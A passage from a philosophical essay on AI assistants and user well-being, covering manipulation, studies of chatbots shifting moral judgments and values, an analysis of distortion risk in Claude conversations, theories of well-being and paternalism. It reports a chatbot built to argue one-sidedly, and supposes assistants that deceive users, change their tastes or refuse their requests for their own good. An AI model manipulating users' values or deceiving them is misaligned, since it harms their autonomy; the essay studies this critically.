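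Mina's reason for taking the course is less obvious. She couldn't yet hear what was good about quartets, and if she had only wanted a good grade she would have been missing the point. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) calls someone in this situation an aspirant, a person trying to acquire a value that she so far grasps only dimly. Callard calls the aspirant's reasons "proleptic", meaning that she acts on them while expecting to understand them better later. In the meantime she may also need cruder motives, such as passing an exam or earning a bar of chocolate. Paul imagines people entering a new life all at once, without being able to assess it in advance. Callard thinks people more often become parents or music lovers gradually, over years, and so share responsibility for who they become.

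Alice may also have been an aspirant when she asked for help with eating better. If so, she wanted to become someone who enjoys healthy food, and an assistant that only blocks her burger orders helps with just a small part of that. Her later request for fast food might then be the kind of lapse that learners have.

But a recruit to a cult also has a dim sense of something wonderful and works hard to see it more clearly. To reply that there is nothing there for the recruit to learn, we need some view about which things are worth valuing, and that brings back the difficulty with Nussbaum's list. People also pick up many harmless tastes through habit and imitation, which hardly respond to reasons. A more reasonable requirement would be that a new want remain open to reasons once the person has it. Mina can still change her mind about quartets, whereas a cult usually tries to make sure its members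 can't change theirs about the leader.

### What makes influence manipulative?

In the interview *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated. Enforcing such a right would require a definition of manipulation. In earlier work, he defined it as influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation, such as subliminal messages. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define it as hidden influence. Their definition also covers subliminal messages, but it fits emotional blackmail less well, because the victim often knows what is happening.

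Someone can also manipulate you with true and relevant arguments by picking only those that support one side. Such arguments engage your capacity for reflection, so it is hard to count this as manipulation under Sunstein's definition. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes that influence is manipulative when the influencer wants to have an effect and chooses a method without caring whether it helps the other person see their reasons. One-sided arguments can count as manipulation on this account, because it depends on why the influencer chose the method. The account also doesn't require a plan to deceive, which makes it easier to apply to AI systems whose training rewarded influence that nobody asked for. It may count much ordinary advertising as manipulation, though not everyone will see that as an objection.

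### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set up something close to the one-sided arguer. They recruited 54 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who is poor at her job, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for a harsher view if it was below 5, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5. For the other four, a different chatbot made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. Participants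 rated each event again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated the events a third time 14 to 16 days later.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a harsher view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Researchers often report such changes as Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how widely they vary). Teng and colleagues report values at follow-up of about 1.05 for leniency and above 2 for harshness, which would be extremely large. Dividing the changes in the table by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings gives about 0.7 and 0.9, which is still large for a five-minute chat. When Teng and colleagues combined both directions and compared them with small talk, the effect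 at follow-up was smaller (*d* = 0.41) and only just statistically significant.

Some of the movement might have happened anyway, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one next time. The researchers checked this by comparing the persuaded ratings with ratings in the small-talk condition that started equally high or low. Immediately after the conversations, only the persuaded ratings had moved. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the small-talk condition also fell, while the persuaded ones barely changed. So the immediate effect looks real, but the lasting effect on people who started with high ratings is probably smaller than the table suggests.

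Teng and colleagues call this a "vulnerability to undetected and lasting manipulation". Their evidence that it was undetected is that participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is weak, since people can notice that a salesman is trying to persuade them and like him anyway. But participants certainly weren't told about the influence, and the objection to hidden influence resembles Colburn's and Christman's. The study reports no measure of whether participants approved of the change once they knew its source, so we can't tell from it whether they were better off as judged by themselves.

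The reasons criterion is harder to apply. The chatbot was instructed to be polite, ask questions and raise considerations such as irreversible harm or the pressure the wrongdoer was under. Participants may have changed their minds because some of these points were good. But the chatbot chose its arguments based on the participant's rating, regardless of how wrong the manager's favouritism actually was. It would tell someone who rated the favouritism at 3 why it was worse than that, and give excuses for it to someone who rated it at 7. On Klenk's account, this is manipulation even if every point was sound.

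### Ten minutes with a neutral one

A chatbot can also change what people care about without being told to. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning one whose plan the researchers filed beforehand, with 200 adults in the United States. Each participant read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when your partner prefers where you live now. After reading each one, they wrote advice to the person facing it and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

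For the second dilemma only, 150 of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed these models to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The main outcome was how much weight people gave personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

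Compared with people who only read the summary, those who talked to a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal values on a six-point scale (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). All three chatbots had a similar effect. Most of the shift came from people giving more importance to their own success and standing, with little sign that they cared less about others. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot and which took most people about six minutes, the difference had almost vanished (between −0.06 and +0.08 points). The chatbot groups had not moved all the way back, though, because about a third of the narrowing came from the comparison group drifting towards personal values too.

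Rahman and colleagues compare the change to a magnet deflecting a compass. They don't call it inauthentic, but the comparison suggests that a person's settled values are the right ones and that the conversation pulled the person away from them. This is closest to Frankfurt's criterion, treating the values a person keeps over the years as the ones they endorse. But the changed values aren't obviously wrong. In another of the dilemmas, a stepfather wants an 18-year-old to study law for the family's reputation. Someone who thinks more about ambition after discussing this may have noticed something they tend to neglect. On the other hand, people who have really learned something don't usually lose it within one more task.

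### Why might one shift last and the other fade?

Teng and colleagues' chatbot gave people arguments about a particular event, which they could remember later. Someone who has considered that the manager's relative may be supporting a family can think of it again whenever the manager comes up. The neutral chatbots seem instead to have changed which values people had in mind. Rahman and colleagues explain the fading this way, citing research in which recently activated ideas affect judgment and then lose their influence. This also fits Dietrich and List's account of salience. Rahman and colleagues mention an earlier 30-minute exercise, aimed at particular values, whose effects were still detectable after four weeks, so targeted persuasion may last longer even when it concerns general values.

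The experiments also measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight events each time, so participants could simply have remembered their previous answers. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items at each stage, so memory was much less likely to affect the answers. Despite the title of their paper, Teng and colleagues have shown changes in judgments about a few events, and perhaps not in moral values. Even judgments about how much punishment the same people deserved showed no overall difference between persuasion and small talk after two weeks. One could test whether values change by persuading people about the manager and asking them two weeks later about a different case of favouritism.

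Even a brief change in what someone wants can be harmful. If talking to a chatbot makes you want a job, and you accept the offer before the effect wears off, you may have the job for years.

### Looking for distortion in real conversations

Neither experiment shows how often such things happen outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would come to believe false things, make value judgments that were not authentically their own, or act against their values. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of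 a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Severe risk of distorted value judgments was rarer but still above 0.01 per cent. Risk was much higher than average in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8 per cent of these showed a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Typically, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude gave a verdict.

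These figures measure the potential for distortion, based on how much of the judging the user hands over to the chatbot. A conversation gets the best rating if the chatbot helps the user clarify their own values, and the worst if the user systematically leaves moral judgments to it. This is a standard about process, closer to Christman's and Colburn's than to one based on approval afterwards. It could classify someone with good reason to trust an adviser as at risk. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to others isn't wrong in itself. They are concerned with whether it leads to judgments at odds with the person's own values, by which they mean deeper principles that each person has to discover for themselves.

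The researchers needed signs in the transcripts that distortion had actually happened. For false beliefs, they looked for users who adopted an implausible theory and acted on it, and found signs of this in 0.048 per cent of conversations. For actions and value judgments, they relied largely on regret. Some users, for example, sent messages that Claude had written for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and found no distorted value judgments.

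The researchers rightly warn against reading much into that zero, since people may regret something later and never tell the chatbot. Paul and Sunstein's objection suggests another reason for caution. If a chatbot really did change someone's values, the person would judge the change by the new values and might have nothing to regret. The father in Pettigrew's example would not show up in this data. False beliefs are easier to detect because we can check them against the facts even when users still hold them, as most of the users who had adopted them did. For values, Sharma and colleagues define distortion by what is authentic but detect it by what people disapprove of afterwards, so their method would miss the cases where the influence was most successful.

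They also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Some cases in the sample were classed as actual distortion of value judgments, and these got a much lower share, partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify them. A thumbs up is a user's own judgment, but made without the time to reflect or the full information that Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test requires. Developers who train a chatbot on such ratings are using about the weakest form of approval afterwards as their criterion.

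## What is good for a person?

A thumbs up shows that a user liked a reply, but not that the reply was good for her. Philosophers use *well-being* to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for someone, rather than useful for getting something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something valuable only as a means.

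Well-being differs from choice, because Alice can unknowingly choose a meal that is bad for her. It also differs from moral goodness. If she gives money to charity, her gift may be morally good and help others, but that doesn't settle whether it is good for her. Enjoyment is harder to separate from well-being, since some philosophers think that nothing else is good for us. But they have to argue for this, because the meaning of "well-being" doesn't imply it.

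Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Most philosophers still use his scheme, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it. Hybrid theories combine elements of more than one family.

### Pleasure and the experience machine

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Their best argument is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit you if you never enjoyed it. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the value of an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. If a burger gives Alice 6 units of pleasure a minute for ten minutes, followed by two hours of indigestion at −1 a minute, the total is 60 − 120 = −60, so she would have been better off without the burger.

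This arithmetic has the odd consequence that an oyster could have a better life than a person. Suppose a good human life contains 100 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, or 8,000 in all. An oyster that felt only 0.01 units a year would exceed that total if it lived for more than 800,000 years. John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are of higher quality and worth more than any amount of the lower kind. But if being nobler makes these pleasures more valuable without making them more pleasant, then pleasantness is not the only thing that matters. Some hedonists accept that the oyster would eventually have the better life.

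In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as those of writing a great novel. You wouldn't know you were plugged in, and the machine would never break down. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

Hedonists can reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it. We enjoy novels and friendships more if we believe they matter in themselves, so we might have this belief because it is useful, even if it is false. This weakens the evidence from the experience machine. But evolution might explain our attachment to pleasure in much the same way, so the reply does not give hedonism a clear advantage.

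To follow hedonism, Alice's assistant would have to measure how she feels from moment to moment and predict how she would feel after different meals. Asking how satisfied she is with her life would not be enough. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that theories equating well-being with life satisfaction are really desire theories, concerned with what people want for their lives as a whole. An assistant that maximised pleasure would also have a reason to deceive her. If blood tests showed that she had an untreatable, fatal illness that would be painless until the end, telling her the results were normal would make her life more pleasant.

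### Getting what you want

On the simplest desire theory, what is good for you is getting what you want, and the more strongly you want something, the more you benefit from getting it. What you want has to actually happen, but you don't have to feel fulfilled when it does. This explains what is wrong with the experience machine, since someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one.

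Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives several arguments for the theory. One is that it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. Another is that the theory can explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them. If we imagine someone who doesn't want them, it is at least as plausible that friendship and knowledge would not benefit her as that they would.

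Economists had a practical reason to favour desires. In 1920, Arthur Pigou held that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he needed something measurable, so he used what people would pay as an indirect measure. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. Russell similarly defines a beneficial machine in terms of people's objectives, not how they feel.

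Some of our desires concern things that barely affect our lives. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that doctors believe is fatal, and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers, but they never meet again and Parfit never finds out. The simple theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe. We could count only desires about a person's own life, but then a devoted fan would gain nothing when her team wins. Heathwood considers counting only desires that a person knows have come true. On that version, a wife's affair does not harm a husband who strongly wants her to be faithful, as long as he never learns of it and it has no other effects on him. Many people who reject the experience machine would reject that conclusion too.

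Benefiting someone can also differ from doing what she asks when her desires concern other people. Suppose a mother's strongest desire, of strength 10, is to pay for her son's education, and to do so she gives up three things she wants for herself, each with strength 4. She appears to be making a sacrifice. But if getting what you most want is always best for you, a well-informed and voluntary sacrifice is impossible. Heathwood replies that we should add up all her desires. She then loses 12 and gains 10, so the choice is a sacrifice. If he is right, a machine that pursued her objectives would pay for the education, while one that pursued her well-being would advise against it. Russell's definition therefore does not describe a machine that does what is best for each person, even if a desire theory is true.

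Another of Parfit's cases shows a problem with adding up desires. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. Every morning you will strongly want another dose, and he will always supply it. Suppose each dose satisfies a desire of strength 10 and frustrates a wish of strength 4 not to be an addict. You gain 6 units a day, so accepting seems good for you, yet few of us would accept. A company that created a craving for its app and then satisfied it could defend itself in the same way.

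Parfit prefers to count only desires about our lives as a whole, or about large parts of them. But some people have no such desires, and others have them without knowing the alternatives, like a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and cannot imagine working as a gardener. Heathwood suggests counting only desires for what a person finds truly appealing, not for everything she is disposed to pursue. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a paper on whether AI systems could have well-being, describes both kinds of desire. On the most common theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. On a hedonic theory, it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. An assistant that learns from Alice's orders gets evidence mainly about what she is disposed to do, so if only the appealing desires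 count, it may have to measure her feelings too.

### What you would want if you knew more

People also want things because they are badly informed. Heathwood's example is someone who is dying for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Most desire theorists respond by counting what people would want if they knew the facts. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how this leads step by step to a more complicated theory:

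1. Something is good for you if and only if you want it.
2. It is good for you if and only if you would want it once you had full information about it and its consequences.
3. It is good for you if and only if you would want it after experiencing every life open to you, understanding all the information, and reasoning well about how to reach your goals.
4. It is good for you if and only if that fully informed version of you, thinking about your actual situation, would want you to want it.

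The third version goes beyond facts because knowing about two films, for example, may not tell you what watching each would be like. The fourth, from the philosopher Peter Railton, is needed because the informed version of you may have very different tastes. If he had learned to love caviar, he might want it for himself, but giving it to you now wouldn't benefit you if you find it disgusting. He can recognise this and want you to have something else.

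This makes your informed self an adviser, and advisers do not always wish people well. He might despise your ignorance and want you to suffer for it. We could require him to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, so the definition of well-being would become circular. Shemmer considers a weaker requirement, that the advice be justifiable at least to someone you have good reason to trust. Suppose the evidence permits but does not require converting to a religion, and your informed self converts. He may want you to convert too, but it may be unreasonable for you to do so. Shemmer thinks this kind of requirement makes the theory coherent, but that its results no longer match our ordinary idea of well-being.

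Connie Rosati made two influential objections to full-information theories in 1995. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates one of them with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants for her. Rosati thinks a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and what the informed self wants for her may not.

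Her other objection is that no adviser could be fully informed about every life. You can try both liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person. But to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or one of stubborn insensitivity to them, you normally have to be a certain kind of person already. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that he would have no settled character from which to prefer one.

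Norlin points out that this does not prove such an adviser is impossible. He also suggests a more modest theory, which asks what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. This avoids the worst of the problem, because Alice could learn what her doctor knows about her condition without becoming somebody else. But the theory would still leave the orphaned monk in his monastery if he could not come to understand life outside.

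The objection about empathy rests on the premise that something can be good for a person only if she is able to care about it. Sarch (2010) rejects this premise, arguing that none of Rosati's five arguments establishes it. If he is right, full-information theories survive the objection, but desire theories lose one of their main attractions, which is that they fit the doubt that people can benefit from things they don't care about.

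Heathwood avoids the need for advisers. He argues that eating the pie is good in itself for the man who wants it, but bad for him overall because the resulting illness will frustrate many of his other desires. This works well for allergies, but less well for Alice if her assistant has soothed her worries so much that she no longer minds being ill.

### Which of Alice's wants would count?

Suppose you wanted for years to go skydiving on your fortieth birthday, but when the day comes you very much don't want to. Most people would say that staying on the ground is better for you, however long you had the earlier desire. R. M. Hare therefore counted a desire only if it was about the time at which the person had it. By his rule, Alice's first request doesn't count when she later wants a burger, because it was a desire about the future.

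Other desire theorists ignore a past desire only if it was conditional on its own persistence, meaning that the person wanted it satisfied only if she still had it when the time came. The wish to skydive was probably conditional in this way. Alice's request was not, since she asked for help precisely in case she changed her mind. This view gives her request some weight but does not settle how much. It would also give weight to a long-abandoned wish that she once called unconditional.

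Later regrets raise a further difficulty for Hare. If you would spend years wishing that you had gone skydiving, perhaps you should have forced yourself to do it. Heathwood notes that we might then count desires about the present and the past but not the future. One possible reason is that people can be aware that a desire about the present or past has been satisfied, but they can't yet experience this for a desire about the future. But an assistant that followed this rule would have an incentive to talk Alice out of her regrets.

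To follow any desire theory, the assistant would have to find out what Alice wants for its own sake, how strongly she wants it, and whether it has happened. Her orders depend on her desires, but also on her beliefs, her budget and what is open. An informed-desire theory also requires the assistant to predict what she would want after learning things she may never learn, and nobody can check that prediction by observing her.

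### Goods that leave a person cold

John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose only aim in life is to count blades of grass. If she knows all the facts and still wants this, an informed-desire theory implies that it is the best life for her. Some people accept that. Others conclude that certain things, such as health, friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Philosophers call this view an objective list theory. It also explains how someone with adaptive preferences can be badly off while getting what she wants.

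Another argument for such lists, which goes back to Aristotle, is that we usually want things because we think they are good. Someone might want to write a great novel, for example, because she thinks it would be worth doing. Desire theorists reverse this and say that writing the novel is good for her because she wants to do it. Perfectionists explain the items on the list by human nature, so they think knowledge is good for us because it develops a characteristic human capacity. Other list theorists think each item is good for us in its own way and the items need no common explanation.

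The hardest case for these theories is a man who has everything on the list, including loyal friends, excellent health and a doctorate, but neither wants nor enjoys any of it. It seems odd to say that his life is going well. Hybrid theorists agree, and hold that such goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. They can therefore say that both this man and the grass-counter are missing something.

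But hybrid theories have trouble with someone who is too depressed to want or enjoy anything. Regular visits from her friends seem good for her even before she can appreciate them. A hybrid theorist could reply that she would care about the visits if she were well, but then we have to ask what an improved version of her would want, as in full-information theories.

An objective list includes some things that are easier for an assistant to measure, such as Alice's blood pressure and perhaps how often she sees her friends. But somebody has to choose the list and decide how to weigh health against friendship. Under a hybrid theory, the assistant would have to measure both the good itself and how Alice feels about it.

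### Four claims about preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI researchers give preferences too large a role, whatever the true theory of well-being. They attack four claims:

1. People's behaviour is roughly what we would expect if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
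2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by this standard.
3. A system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. A system aligned with several people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Researchers who model people as maximisers usually allow for mistakes. They often assume that the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to

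exp(β × expected utility of *c*),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If salad is worth 2 to Alice and a burger 1, she picks salad half the time when β is 0, about 73 per cent of the time when it is 1, and about 95 per cent when it is 3. But real mistakes follow patterns. If Alice orders burgers every Friday because she is too tired to think, this model may conclude that she prefers burgers on Fridays. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making good use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices they thought about for longer. This is reasonable, though people also spend longer on choices they find difficult, and in the kidney experiments of Keswani and colleagues those who took longer gave less stable answers.

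A simple reward function also has trouble with commitments. If it scores each meal without any record of what came before, it cannot express the value of keeping to a plan, which was the point of Alice's first request. A utility function over whole histories can do this, but it still assumes that Alice can compare every pair of options. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study of two experiments in which standard models of rational preference did not fit the choices of about half the participants.

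The most important objection is that preferences leave out people's reasons. Alice might prefer salad because she values her health, because it is cheap, or because she doesn't want to eat animals. These reasons would lead her to different choices if the salad contained bacon, and an assistant that knew only her past choices could not predict what she would do. A defender of preferences could add the missing detail by asking her to compare many more meals, but it would be more direct to ask for her reasons.

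The objection to expected utility as a standard of rationality is that people need not be able to rank every option. Someone may be unable to rank life in a democracy where she risks poverty against life in a secure country without political freedom. Critics of this objection say she can be exploited. Suppose she swaps "the democracy plus £100" for the secure country, and then swaps that for the democracy without the £100. She had no preference against either swap, but she is now £100 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that she can refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap. This seems to answer the argument, although she has to remember what she gave up.

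One objection to satisfying a single person's preferences is that these preferences change, depend on other people and can be harmful. Appealing to informed preferences does not help when someone simply comes to value different things. An objection to combining several people's preferences is partly that their answers may not address what the designers need to know. For example, users who say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories have not said that it should be allowed to write them.

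### The good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align an AI system with norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows exactly what a user wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the user make an informed choice without pretending that one option is best. It recognises that the user's values can take priority over their immediate requests, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people.

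Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already do some of this. When companies pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, they usually ask which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless rather than which one the raters would most enjoy, so the ratings are evidence about a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that reward functions are adequate for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against comfort.

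Under this ideal, when Alice asks for a burger, her assistant can sensibly remind her that she asked it to refuse and find out whether she has reconsidered, though it still needs a way to recognise a genuine change of mind. A role's norms also often refer to someone's well-being. We expect a good doctor to promote her patients' health, and a good assistant presumably shouldn't help people ruin their lives without comment. A role can narrow the question of what is good for a person, since a dietitian needs no view about friendship, but a general-purpose assistant has a much broader role.

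Someone also has to write the norms, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them. They acknowledge that people may not agree, but think it easier to agree on principles than on a ranking of all outcomes. Where negotiation is impractical, they suggest following norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This may work for common situations, but the result depends on how we imagine those people, just as it does when we ask what Alice would want if she were informed. They add that where a system hardly affects others, each person can have one that follows her own goals. Alice's dinner is mostly such a case, but her own goals conflict. Li also warns that groups with fewer resources might end up with worse systems, because good norms would depend on communities having the institutions to discuss them.

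### Supporting flourishing without choosing a theory

In *Positive Alignment* (May 2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue that AI safety research concentrates on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI systems that remain safe and also actively support human flourishing, in ways that users and communities choose.

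They describe four families of theory, treating perfectionism separately from objective lists, and decline to choose one. They think the elements of these theories support each other. For example, someone who develops self-mastery can achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. They also warn that a system trained to maximise a single measure, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the flourishing it is supposed to serve.

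Their suggested measurements go well beyond ratings of single replies. Researchers would follow users over time and track their mood, loneliness, autonomy, skill and resilience. Such studies are slow, so they also propose using short-term changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others to predict long-term effects. Researchers would also check whether a system helps someone finish a task while teaching her to do it alone. On this measure, an assistant that taught Alice to cook would do better than one that ordered every meal for her.

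These are useful things to measure, but they are not neutral between the theories. A hedonist would care about Alice's cooking only if it led to more pleasure, and a desire theorist only if she wanted to cook or if it helped her get other things she wanted. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that conflicts remain when developers train a system on several principles and let an AI model judge its answers. Whenever the principles disagree, that model settles the moral question, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. They also write that when values fundamentally conflict, designing AI becomes "an inescapable exercise in normative choice". They leave open when a system may resist what a user says she wants.

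### Combining the theories for Alice

Suppose Alice's assistant can either order burgers whenever she asks or always refuse. Its designers score a year of each policy from 0 to 10 on how much she would enjoy it, how well it would satisfy her desires, and how healthy she would be. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Enjoyment | Desires | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order when asked | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Always refuse | 4 | 5 | 8 |

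With equal weights, ordering averages 5.3 and refusing 5.7, so the assistant should refuse. If enjoyment gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, ordering scores 4 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 6 and refusing scores 2 + 1.25 + 2 = 5.25, so it should order. A hedonist and a list theorist would have reasons to choose different weights, so designers who agree to include every theory still have to decide which weights to use.

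They could instead act only when all the theories agree, but here two favour ordering and one favours refusing. Or they could use a hybrid rule on which health benefits Alice only as far as she enjoys the life that goes with it. Each option's score is then the lower of her scores for enjoyment and health, which gives ordering 2 and refusing 4. But if she came to hate her healthy meals and her enjoyment fell to 1, refusing would score 1 and the assistant should order. The assistant could also improve the score by changing her tastes.

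Combining theories is still useful when one option is at least as good as the others on every measure. If the assistant found a healthier burger that Alice liked just as much, for example, it might score 8, 6 and 8, which is at least as good as either policy on each measure. Designers can also use the separate scores to see when a choice depends on a disputed weighting, and have the assistant ask Alice in those cases. This is a reasonable design, but not a complete specification, because her answer may depend on when the assistant asks.

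Laukkonen and colleagues would let Alice decide how the system should support her. They describe users authorising a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, much as she did in her first request. But they also want people to keep control over these goals, and her second request looks like an attempt to use that control. Letting her set the weights therefore requires deciding which request to follow.

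Even a correct theory of well-being would not settle whether the assistant may refuse Alice's request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can believe certain lives are better for people whatever they want, and also believe that nobody may interfere with people's choices for their own good. The designers might be sure that Alice would be better off without the burger and still think she is entitled to order it.

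## When may an AI system help someone against their wishes?

Much of the careful thinking about when it is acceptable to override people's wishes for their own good comes from bioethics. Doctors faced this question with patients long before programmers faced it with users.

### Benefit, benevolence and beneficence

A benefit is an effect that makes a person's life go better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* uses "benevolence" for the character trait of being disposed to act for other people's good, and "beneficence" for actions and rules that aim at that good. A restaurant that switches to a healthier oil because it is cheaper benefits its customers without being benevolent. A neighbour who brings a sick man celery soup, not knowing that he is allergic to it, is benevolent and acts beneficently but does him no good.

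An AI system's effect on someone's welfare can differ from what its designers intended. Suppose a salad chain pays the makers of Alice's assistant a commission, so they program it to recommend salads. Her health improves, although nobody intended that. Another company might design its assistant to improve her health, but the assistant relies on outdated advice and makes her health worse. Its designers were benevolent, whether or not the machine has anything like a motive.

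Whether an assistant cares about Alice can affect how well it helps her, even though she may not mind as long as it helps. A nurse who cares about a patient, for example, is likely to notice when the treatment has stopped working. If a machine has no such concern, its designers have to make it check whether its help is still working.

### Is there a duty to help?

In 1978 a US commission published the Belmont Report, which based the ethics of research on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made "do no harm" a separate principle, and medical students now learn all four. Under these principles, a surgeon should avoid injuring her patient (non-maleficence), try to cure him (beneficence), operate only if he agrees (respect for autonomy), and treat him no worse than other patients who are equally ill (justice).

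The principles can conflict, since surgery injures people to cure them, and no fixed ranking settles every case. But in many countries, law and ethics now firmly prohibit doctors from imposing treatment on a competent patient who validly refuses it, even if the patient will die without it.

A patient's consent also can't make up for poor care. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, compare a chatbot that screens patients for depression with software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Patients can reasonably choose whether to talk to the chatbot, but they usually can't opt out of the sepsis warnings. The hospital needs good evidence that either system works before using it. A hospital that asks patients to accept an unreliable system is treating a failure of beneficence as a matter of autonomy.

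Philosophers disagree about whether helping people is a duty at all. Bernard Gert thought that we are morally required not to harm others, while helping them is only an ideal, except for people such as doctors whose roles require it. Most philosophers accept at least a duty of easy rescue. On one influential version, you must help if someone is at risk of a serious loss, your action is necessary to prevent it and likely to succeed, and your sacrifice would be small compared with the benefit.

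Peter Singer originally asked for much more, arguing that we must prevent bad things whenever we can without sacrificing anything of comparable importance. Liam Murphy limits each person's duty to a fair share. Suppose ten people could each give £100 towards a £1,000 well, but five refuse. Murphy would ask the other five for £100 each, while under Singer's principle each would owe £200 if they could spare it.

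This debate is mostly about how much helpers must give up. An assistant with no life of its own to disrupt could help Alice all day, so the limits on its help must come mainly from her wishes and the burden on other people. Gert's exception for roles would probably cover a company that sells an assistant to improve people's diets. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise think that designing a system to promote flourishing brings extra moral and legal responsibility, though they leave open to whom its makers should answer when it fails.

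### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means overriding what someone is known to want, for their own good. In Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he speaks only Japanese, so we can't warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back because he may not know about the danger, but would let him cross if he understood the risk and still wanted to. A hard paternalist may stop him even then.

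Suppose Alice orders a burger without knowing that the sauce contains something she is allergic to. A soft paternalist can approve of an assistant that holds the order until she has read a warning. Only a hard paternalist can approve of an assistant that refuses the order when she knows how the burger will affect her and still wants it.

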